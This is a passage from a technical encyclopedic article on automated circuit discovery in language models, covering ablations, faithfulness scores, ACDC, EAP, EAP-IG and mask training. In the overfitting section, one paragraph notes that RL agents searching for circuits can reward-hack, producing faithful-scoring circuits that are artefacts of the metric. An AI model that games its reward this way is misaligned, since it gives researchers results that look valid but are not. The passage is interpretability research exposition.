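# Automated circuit discovery and the faithfulness scores it optimises

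## What a circuit is and how its faithfulness is scored

Automated circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the part of a neural network that carries out a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The methods treat the network as a graph of connected components and search for a small subgraph, the circuit, that still does the task when researchers overwrite everything outside it. Faithfulness measures how closely the network's behaviour after this overwriting matches its original behaviour.

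Researchers first looked for circuits by hand. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, described three steps common to this and similar studies: choosing a behaviour with prompts and a metric, deciding how finely to divide the network, and removing connections while monitoring the metric. They automated the last step. Faithfulness is now used both to guide the search and as evidence that it succeeded. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question this dual use, since a better search helps only if better circuits receive better scores.

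### The network as a computation graph

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). It outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The transformer computes the logits through a stack of layers containing attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, while MLPs are small networks that process each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP.

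These components do not simply hand their results to the next layer. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, that works as a running sum: a component reads the sum, computes something and adds its output. Leaving aside some rescaling, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write one layer as

*x*(*i*+1) = *x*(*i*) + outputs of the heads in layer *i* + output of the MLP in layer *i*

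Each component receives the sum of the input and the outputs of all earlier components. Because each output is a separate term in this sum, one can draw an edge from every earlier component to every later one, however many layers lie between them. A head receives edges from the input and from every component in the layers below. An MLP receives the same edges, plus one from each head in its own layer. The output node receives edges from the input and from every head and MLP.

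*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The rules above give the same total if each head is counted as having three inputs: the query and key, which together determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies from there. There are then 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. A mask that keeps or drops each edge has 2^32,491 possible settings, too many for any search to try them all.

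The same network can be drawn as a graph with different nodes. Some researchers use single neurons, and Wang and colleagues used heads at particular token positions. Researchers can also choose whether to overwrite nodes or edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that overwriting a node changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one component receives. Overwriting edges therefore tests claims about connections more precisely.

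### One task and one ablation

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task that has become the standard test case. A clean prompt reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". A simple rule is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The indirect object comes first in ABBA prompts, like the one above, and second in BABA prompts ("When John and Mary…"). GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

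A corrupted prompt is a near copy in which the right answer changes or disappears. If the second clause begins "Mary gave a drink to", the answer becomes "John".

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads, which make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs when each head is counted only at the token positions where it acts. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first and signal its position. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads (heads that recognise a repeated pattern) produce the same signal by a longer route. Four S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John", so that they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes Negative Name Mover Heads, which work against the right answer, and Backup Name Mover Heads, which take over the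 copying if the Name Mover Heads are disabled.

An ablation of the four S-Inhibition Heads shows how such a claim can be tested. The experimenter first runs the corrupted prompt and stores the four heads' outputs. The repeated name in that prompt is "Mary", so the stored outputs direct attention away from "Mary". The experimenter then runs the clean prompt, replaces the four heads' outputs with the stored ones and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The Name Mover Heads now attend to "John" and copy it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name's lead was nearly as large as the right name's had been on the same prompt.

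This ablation hits the circuit and destroys the behaviour. A faithfulness test leaves the circuit alone, overwrites the complement (everything else in the graph) and checks that the behaviour survives. For a circuit made of edges, Hanna and colleagues set the input of each component *v* to

sum over all edges *u* → *v* of [ *i* · *z*(*u*) + (1 − *i*) · *z*′(*u*) ]

where *i* is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if not, *z*(*u*) is the output of component *u* in the current run, and *z*′(*u*) is its stored output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge kept, this is an ordinary clean run, and with none kept it is equivalent to a run on the corrupted prompt. One detail matters a good deal later on: *z*(*u*) comes from the current run, in which *u* may itself have received overwritten inputs. The components inside the circuit do not simply replay what they did in the intact network.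 They compute afresh, on different inputs.

### What to write over the complement

Zero ablation replaces a signal with zeros. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant term. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results.

They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average removes information that varies across the set but keeps what the prompts have in common. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which the circuit is supposed to work out. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, separately for each template so that the grammatical roles lined up. These averages still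 contain the information that a name should come next.

Resample ablation inserts the value recorded on another prompt, usually the corrupted one. The S-Inhibition Heads above were ablated this way. Conmy and colleagues prefer this method, citing the argument that zeros and means both take the network too far from activations that can actually occur. Hanna and colleagues regard means as a reasonable substitute in practice. The choice of the other prompt matters here too. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely, whereas changing it to "Mary" reverses the answer.

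Mean and resample ablation preserve the information that the clean prompt shares with the replacement prompts, including the fact that a name comes next. Zero ablation removes this information, so the circuit has to supply it too. The same circuit can therefore get different scores under different ablations.

### Logit difference, KL divergence and answer agreement

The next step is to measure how well the behaviour survived the ablation. On IOI, the most common measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of a related patching technique, reports an average of about 3.5 for GPT-2 small, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Logit differences also reflect a component's effect more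 consistently than probabilities do. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The weakness of the logit difference is that it compares only two tokens. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. Suppose the intact network gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other tokens 49.6%, while the circuit gives them 70%, 2% and 28%. The ratio between the two names is 35 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is the same and the circuit counts as a perfect match.

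KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) does register the change. It compares the two complete distributions over the next token *t*:

KL = sum over *t* of *p*_network(*t*) · log( *p*_network(*t*) / *p*_circuit(*t*) )

The KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the invented example it is about 0.10, even with all other tokens lumped together. Conmy and colleagues use it to guide their search. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, so it suits any task, but it also penalises the circuit for failing to reproduce parts of the output unrelated to the two names.

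Answer agreement is coarser. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact network, mistakes included:

agreement = average over prompts of ( 1 if the two answers match, 0 if not )

Task accuracy, which Chen and colleagues report, instead counts correct answers; on IOI, an answer is correct if the right name has a higher probability than the other one. Neither measure shows how far one answer was ahead of the other. Geng and colleagues note that a small change can flip an answer when the two are nearly tied, while a much larger change elsewhere can leave it the same. In their tests, an edge version of the hand-found IOI circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99% of held-out prompts (prompts not used in the search). Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. The two figures come from different ablations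 and different scores, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of either the ablation or the score.

### Turning the score into a percentage

A logit difference of 3.0 means little without a scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the form that has become common:

faithfulness = ( *m*(*C*) − *m*(empty) ) / ( *m*(*M*) − *m*(empty) )

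Here *m* is the chosen metric, *C* the circuit, *M* the intact network and "empty" the network with everything ablated. If the logit difference is 3.0 for the circuit, 0.2 for the empty network and 3.6 for the intact network, the score is (3.0 − 0.2) / (3.6 − 0.2), or 82%. A circuit scores 0% if it matches the empty network on this metric and 100% if it matches the intact network.

Wang and colleagues did not include an empty circuit in their calculation. They measured the gap between network and circuit as 0.46, which is 13% of the network's 3.56, and subtracted that from 100% to get 87%. Percentages from the two formulas are not interchangeable, but they are close when the empty circuit's value is small.

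Scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. In the example, a circuit with a logit difference of −0.5 would score −21%, and one with 4.0 would score 112%. Scores above 100% are easy to get on IOI, because a circuit without the Negative Name Mover Heads lacks the part of the network that suppresses the right answer. If the network and the empty circuit perform almost alike, the denominator approaches zero and the percentage becomes meaningless. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) marks such a score as invalid and returns no number.

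The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the network has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 3 and 2, ignoring the empty circuit for simplicity. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives the circuit 100%, although it matches the network on neither prompt. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher values than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing the averages.

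### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues thought faithfulness was not enough, and set three criteria. For a set of components, *F* is the average logit difference when everything outside that set is ablated. *C* \ *K* is the circuit without the components in *K*.

- Faithfulness: | *F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*) | is small.
- Completeness: | *F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*) | is small for every subset *K* of the circuit.
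- Minimality: for every component *v* of the circuit there is some set *K* of other components such that | *F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*) | is large.

Their example for completeness is a network with two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that includes only one leaves out half of what the network uses. The completeness test detects this omission because removing the first circuit leaves nothing in the explanation, while the network can still do the task with the second. Minimality needs its set *K* because of the same redundancy. When the explanation includes both circuits, removing a component from one changes nothing unless the other circuit is also removed.

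Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small when they ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, but random choices of *K* showed that it was incomplete. The full circuit passed with random choices of *K* but failed when the researchers searched step by step for the worst *K*, where the mismatch reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Each head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of barely 1%.

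Checking every *K* is impractical, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Later work often checks only one *K*, the whole circuit, which is a much weaker test than the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, apply the normalised formula to the circuit's complement instead of the circuit and call the result completeness. A perfect circuit then has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, because nothing useful remains once it is ablated.

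Neither faithfulness nor completeness, in either version, keeps a circuit small. If the circuit is the whole network, there is no complement to overwrite, so *F*(*C*) equals *F*(*M*) and the faithfulness score is 100%. The completeness test then compares the network with itself, so the circuit passes both tests even though it explains nothing. A search therefore has to limit the number of edges, penalise each edge it keeps, or drop edges whose removal has little effect. This usually sacrifices some faithfulness, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) observes. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 85% of the network's performance with 1–2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 small.

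Mueller and colleagues score a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under the curve favours methods that find small circuits with high performance. The area between the curve and the 100% line measures the distance from the network's own behaviour. Faithfulness above 100% increases both areas, which improves the first score but worsens the second. Penalising size still does not identify a unique circuit, and Chen and colleagues show that quite different circuits can have the same score.

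### Three kinds of overfitting

A search that keeps whatever raises the score can overfit, producing a circuit that does well on what the search optimised but fails to match the network elsewhere. The usual precaution is to score the circuit on held-out prompts, but whether this helps depends on what the search has overfitted to.

A high faithfulness score may depend on the particular prompts in the sample. Searches often use few prompts; Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, found averages over 10 to 100 prompts stable enough. If "Mary" happens to be the answer in most of a small sample, an edge that makes "Mary" a more likely output will look useful. The score drops on a large enough set of new prompts from the same templates, because they don't share this coincidence. Arora and colleagues guard against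 this by finding circuits on 300 pairs of prompts and scoring them on 40 other pairs. Mueller and colleagues use a private test set with names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

A circuit can overfit to the type of prompt and still pass that check. Suppose every prompt in the search has the order ABBA. A circuit that copies the first name in the sentence would get all of them right, along with all held-out ABBA prompts, but it would fail on BABA prompts. Detecting this requires testing the circuit on other types of prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does this by finding IOI circuits on one variant of the task and scoring them on others, including passive sentences and sentences with three people.

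A search can also overfit to the score and the ablation. A search that maximises logit difference may select edges that lower the logit for "John" without raising the one for "Mary", or edges that happen to work well with the inserted values. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits by reinforcement learning, treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a circuit can be highly faithful and still be an artefact of the reward. New prompts of any type may not reveal the problem, because scoring them with the same metric and ablation leaves the same loophole. Detecting it requires a different score, a different ablation, or a network whose circuit is already known.

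## Search by testing or estimating the effect of each edge

GPT-2 small has too many combinations of edges to test them all, so most automated methods measure or estimate how much each edge matters, then build a circuit from the edges that matter most. This works well only when the edges' individual effects add up to their combined effect.

### The difficulty of an exact search

A problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy if its structure lets an algorithm skip nearly all of them. Navigation software finds the shortest route across a country this way. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether circuit discovery allows a similar shortcut. They studied multilayer perceptrons and treated each neuron as a node. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit of limited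 size that, with all other neurons removed, gives the same output as the whole network on one input.

This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder still. The problem is no easier for shallow networks. Settling for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one doesn't help either, since Adolfi and colleagues also obtained hardness results for several kinds of approximate and probabilistic search. A version in which the surrounding neurons take their values from other inputs, as in resample ablation, is also hard.

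These are worst-case results. Trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. The proofs also concern circuits of neurons that reproduce the output exactly, whereas a faithfulness score accepts an approximate match. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate circuits to future work. The proofs therefore do not show that a 90% faithful circuit of 400 edges between heads and MLPs is hard to find.

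A more modest goal, and an easy one to reach, is what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. Such a circuit can be found by removing neurons one at a time, in any order, until the behaviour breaks. This must happen at some point, because the whole network shows the behaviour and an empty one does not. The set just before the breaking removal is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many useless neurons. Adolfi and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of ACDC, which also removes one part at a time. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

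### ACDC: delete an edge and measure the change

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) is the search algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. It needs a computation graph *G*, a set of clean prompts, a corrupted version of each and a threshold τ. It first runs the corrupted prompts and stores the signal on every edge. It then starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output:

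```
H = all edges of G
for each node v, from the output back to the input:
    for each edge w → v:
        H_new = H without the edge w → v
        if KL(G, H_new) − KL(G, H) < τ:
            H = H_new
return H
```

KL(*G*, *H*) is the average KL divergence between the intact network's predictions and those of circuit *H* under resample ablation. Suppose the current circuit has a divergence of 0.040 and the threshold τ is 0.010. Removing the next edge raises the divergence to 0.043, and because this rise of 0.003 is below τ, ACDC deletes the edge. Removing the following edge would raise the divergence from 0.043 to 0.060, a rise of 0.017, so ACDC keeps that edge.

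The backward order is useful because the search has already tested all of a component's outgoing edges by the time it reaches that component. If none of them remain, nothing that enters the component can affect the output, so deleting its incoming edges doesn't change the divergence, and the search removes them too. Conmy and colleagues test the edges into each node starting with those from later layers, and this order affected the result in one of their experiments.

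ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence by less than a chosen threshold. The threshold determines the size of the circuit, but researchers cannot specify a size directly, such as 400 edges, so they run ACDC with several thresholds and choose among the results. The threshold limits the increase from each deletion but not the total. If 30,000 deletions each raised the divergence by 0.0001, all of them would pass a threshold of 0.001, but together they would raise it by 3. Even with a low threshold, researchers therefore need to measure the faithfulness of the final circuit separately.

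ACDC can use scores other than KL divergence, and the choice affects which components it keeps. If the search maximises logit difference, deleting an edge that works against the right answer improves the score, so ACDC always removes that edge. In Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments, searches guided by logit difference found none of the Negative Name Mover Heads. KL divergence penalises any change in the network's predictions, including an improvement, but searches using it still found these heads only at very small thresholds.

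The method did better on Greater-Than, a task with prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with two digits above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on completing a repeated name ("Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"), scoring circuits by their KL divergence on held-out prompts. Among circuits with more than 20 edges, ACDC's were slightly better for their size than those from two competing methods.

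ACDC is slow because it runs the network on all the prompts once for each edge, which makes more than 32,000 runs for GPT-2 small. The number of edges, and so the number of runs, grows roughly with the square of the number of components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) overstates this growth by describing it as exponential in the number of nodes. Doubling the number of layers gives about four times as many edges and makes each run about twice as long, so the search takes about eight times as long. This growth still makes ACDC impractical for large models.

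### EAP: estimate all the effects at once

Syed and colleagues replaced the separate tests with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge at once. EAP builds on a shortcut that Neel Nanda had proposed for activation patching, which inserts activations from one run of a model into another.

Let *L*(*e*) be the score as a function of the signal *e* on one edge, with everything else left as it is on the clean prompt. If *e*′ is the signal on the corrupted prompt, the true effect of ablating the edge is *L*(*e*′) − *L*(*e*). The gradient of *L* at *e* tells how fast the score changes as the signal starts to move away from its clean value. If the score kept changing at the same rate all the way to *e*′, then

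*L*(*e*′) − *L*(*e*) ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · gradient of *L* at *e*

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the score changes linearly with the signal. If the signal were a single number that fell from 0.5 to 0.2, and the gradient were 4, the estimated effect would be −0.3 × 4 = −1.2. Real signals are vectors, so the calculation multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and adds the results.

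The estimate is cheap because edges share most of the work. A component's input is the sum of the signals it receives, so the gradient is the same for every edge that enters it. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the score is

EAP(*u* → *v*) = ( *z*′(*u*) − *z*(*u*) ) · *g*(*v*)

Here *z*(*u*) and *z*′(*u*) are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, and *g*(*v*) is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of *v*. One forward pass on each prompt gives the outputs. One backward pass, the calculation that normally provides gradients during training, gives *g*(*v*) for all components at once. EAP therefore needs only three passes for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are. Syed and colleagues average each edge's score over a set of such pairs, rank the edges by absolute score and keep the top *k*.

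EAP uses the gradient of the faithfulness score, so it cannot use scores whose gradient is zero. Answer agreement stays constant until an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean run, because the network being scored is the intact network itself. Its gradient there is also zero, so every edge would get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used task-specific scores such as logit difference.

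Syed and colleagues also compared the estimates with real ablations, using a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects (*R*² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. To find out why, they gradually moved the signals on the worst-estimated edges from their clean to their corrupted values. The score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

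Despite these errors, EAP came closer overall than ACDC to the circuits found by hand on three tasks. Syed and colleagues found this surprising, since EAP only approximates the kind of measurement ACDC makes. They got better results than with EAP alone by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept. They recommended this combination, which limits ACDC's compute-intensive tests to a much smaller graph.

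### EAP-IG: average the gradient along the way

An important edge may still rank high if its estimated effect is twice too large, but an estimate of zero removes it. Suppose the score is min(*a*, 1), where *a* is the signal on one edge. On the clean prompt *a* is 2 and on the corrupted prompt it is 0, so ablating the edge lowers the score from 1 to 0. But small changes in *a* around 2 leave the score at 1, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates the effect as −2 × 0 = 0.

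Hanna and colleagues' method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), avoids this by also using gradients at points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 0 as *a* falls from 2 to 1, then 1 as *a* falls from 1 to 0. Its average over the path is 0.5, and multiplying this by the change in *a* gives −2 × 0.5 = −1, the true effect. The estimate is exact because adding up a function's slope along a path always gives its total change.

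In practice, the average is taken over a few points. Hanna and colleagues use five, evenly spaced from just after the corrupted prompt to the clean one. In the example, these points are *a* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, where the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4 and the estimated effect is −0.8, which is close enough to the true effect to keep the edge. With more points, the estimate approaches −1.

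A real network has thousands of edges, and following a separate path for each would undo the savings. EAP-IG instead blends the two prompts at the input. The network turns each token into a vector before the first layer, so one can feed it vectors that lie, say, 40% of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The score of an edge becomes

EAP-IG(*u* → *v*) = ( *z*′(*u*) − *z*(*u*) ) · average of *g*(*v*) over *m* blended inputs

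With *m* = 5, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. It also makes KL divergence usable, because a blended input produces different predictions from the clean prompt, so the gradient is no longer zero. However, EAP-IG does not in general converge on the effect of ablating a single edge, even with many points. The exact result in the example relied on *a* moving alone and in a straight line, whereas changing the input changes all signals in the network together.

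Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. As a third method, they measured the effect of ablating each edge separately, which shows what EAP would achieve without estimation errors. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores, and up to 2,000 edges where no smaller circuit was faithful. The table gives normalised faithfulness, where 1 means 100%.

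| Task | Example prompt and answer | EAP and EAP-IG | Circuits from real ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to": "Mary" | both level off at about 0.6 | soon above 0.8 when logit difference is the score |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that": "she" | both reach more than 0.8 | better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17": 42 or higher | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher for small circuits | no clear lead |
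| Capital and country | "Tirana, the capital of": "Albania" | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at all sizes | no clear lead |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": "are" | EAP-IG far ahead; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | avoid EAP's failure |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other": "gems" | EAP-IG far ahead, with a growing gap | below EAP-IG with KL divergence |

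EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement shows how a few bad estimates can ruin a circuit. EAP selected many heads without any of the edges that lead into them. These heads receive only corrupted signals, so they contribute nothing to the circuit. Hanna and colleagues removed them before scoring, which left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. A faithful circuit for this task needs the edge from the input to the first MLP, and the other methods gave that edge a high score.

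The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms EAP because it estimates the effects of ablation more accurately. Its total error was not consistently lower than EAP's. Its scores correlated better with the true effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but EAP reproduced the ranking of all edges better. EAP-IG did better among the top 50 or so edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG scores the few most critical edges correctly, which matters more for faithfulness than correctly ordering the thousands of edges that have little effect.

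The way edges are selected after scoring also affects the circuit. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits from a greedy search over the scored edges than from taking the top *n*. They used absolute scores so that edges with a strong negative effect could enter the circuit. Selecting only positive scores would have given circuits that perform better on the task but leave out part of the mechanism. Their best hypernymy result came from EAP-IG with KL divergence, which produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while neither set of real ablation scores did. However, they suspected that, even with absolute scores, this circuit might be missing important heads that work against the right answer, and that this might explain its faithfulness.

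Researchers still use EAP-IG to find circuits in 2026. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* applies it to arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

### Correcting the estimate for curvature

Recent work has also returned to the original estimate to find out where its errors come from. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor approximation, which describes how the gradient itself changes:

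true effect = *δ* · *g* + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

Here *δ* is the change in a component's activation, *g* is the gradient, and *H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that captures the curvature of the score. The whole table would take a lot of computation, but the formula uses only the product of *H* and *δ*, which takes one additional backward pass.

Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, which the change passes through to reach the output. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature left errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

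The same term can help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate. If the ratio is close to 0, the estimate is probably sound, but if it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. They propose scoring all components with the first-order estimate, which takes little compute, and correcting only those with a high ratio.

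This correction assumes that the score curves smoothly. In the min(*a*, 1) example, the gradient and curvature at *a* = 2 are both zero, so the corrected estimate is still zero. Zhang and Wang also have a version that divides the change into several steps and applies the correction at each one. With five steps, it would give −0.8 in the example, the same as the average over five gradients. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. Ordinary integrated gradients would have needed about 25 days per task on one graphics processor at that scale.

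### When single effects do not add up

Even perfect estimates of each edge's effect would not guarantee a faithful circuit, as Hanna and colleagues' results on IOI and hypernymy suggest. The effect of ablating one edge is measured with all other edges intact, but a circuit has to work when nearly all edges are ablated. When two components *i* and *j* are ablated together, the second-order effect in Zhang and Wang's formula includes a term for each component and an interaction term, *δ*ᵢᵀ*H*ᵢⱼ*δ*ⱼ. Their correction omits the interaction term because it does not affect the ranking of components by their separate effects, but it does affect the faithfulness of the circuit built from that ranking. Measuring all the interactions is infeasible for large graphs such as that of GPT-2 small, which has about 528 million pairs of edges.

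A variation on the earlier example shows how this can affect a search. Let the score be min(*a* + *b*, 1), where *a* and *b* are the signals on two edges, each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Either edge alone gives the full score, but with neither the score is 0.

| Method | Fall in score for *a* | Fall in score for *b* | Edges kept | Score of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
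| Ablating each edge separately | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| ACDC, testing *a* first | 0 | 1 | *b* | 1 |
| EAP-IG, with many points | 0.5 | 0.5 | both | 1 |

Ablating each edge separately gives exact effects here but produces a useless circuit. ACDC does better because it tests *b* after removing *a*. Its circuit is faithful but incomplete, and which edge it contains depends on the order of the tests. EAP-IG keeps both edges because blending the inputs lowers *a* and *b* together, bringing their sum below 1, where the gradient is nonzero. Lowering both together, an apparent flaw in the approximation, may be one reason why EAP-IG sometimes produces more faithful circuits than exact measurements of single edges, though Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation.

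ACDC tests edges one at a time, so it can keep edges that could be removed together. Suppose one edge raises the logit for "Mary" by 1 and another lowers it by 1. If deleting either edge alone changes the predictions by more than the threshold, ACDC keeps both, even though deleting the pair would change nothing. Whether this is a mistake depends on the aim. A circuit without the pair would be smaller and equally faithful, but it would leave out two edges that affect the network's output.

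The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one example of redundancy. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) found it on a large scale in cross-layer transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the computations of a language model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. Only a small share of these features are active on any prompt. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as a word that begins with "J", and can write its output directly to several later layers. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders because their features are usually easier to interpret than neurons or whole MLPs.

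Chen, He and Mesgarani ablated the features one at a time, as a baseline in the style of ACDC, and found that most had no effect. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, about 5,190 features were active on an average prompt, but only about 185 (3.6%) changed the result when ablated alone. In Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, about 255 of 4,188 (6.1%) did. They attribute this to redundancy and to other features compensating for the missing one. Some effects may also have been too small for the computer's numerical precision to register.

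Because of these zeros, the baseline can rank only the top 200 or so features, and its choices beyond that are effectively random. Chen, He and Mesgarani compared it with a gradient estimate similar to EAP, measuring the KL divergence between the original model and the selected features on IOI. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best 50 features according to single ablations gave a divergence of 1.26, slightly better than the 1.33 from the gradient estimate. With 800 features, the divergence was 0.22 for the gradient estimate and 1.13 for single ablations. Gemma-2-2B showed the same pattern. The gradient estimate also took much less compute, since it needed one forward and one backward pass per prompt instead of more than 4,000 forward passes.

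An estimate that takes little compute can also be the starting point for testing a limited number of interactions. Chen, He and Mesgarani take the features that fall just short of selection and pair each with eight that rank well above the cutoff. They measure how much more of the behaviour each pair restores together than the sum of what the two features restore alone, and move features with a large surplus up the ranking. A detector for words beginning with "J" gained a place this way, as it strengthened the effect of a detector for given names. For circuits of 50 features in Llama-3.2-1B, the new ranking reduced the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22, about what the plain gradient estimate achieved with 75 features. At 200 features the two rankings performed equally well.

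## Search by training a mask over the whole network

Scoring edges one at a time misses effects that appear only in combination. Other methods train a mask over all the edges at once. They freeze the network's weights and give each edge a trainable number that controls how much of its signal passes. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers until a small circuit behaves like the intact network.

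### Turning the mask into trainable gates

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the search as an optimisation problem. Among all circuits up to a chosen size, the aim is to find the one whose predictions have the lowest average KL divergence from the network's. Gradient descent cannot solve this directly, because an edge is either in the circuit or out of it, and a yes-or-no choice has no gradient. The usual solution is to let the mask value *i* of an edge vary between 0 and 1, so that the edge from *u* passes

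*i* · *z*(*u*) + (1 − *i*) · *z*′(*u*)

This is the earlier formula for ablating edges, except that the mask value *i* can now be fractional. For example, *i* = 0.7 gives a blend of 70% current signal and 30% corrupted signal.

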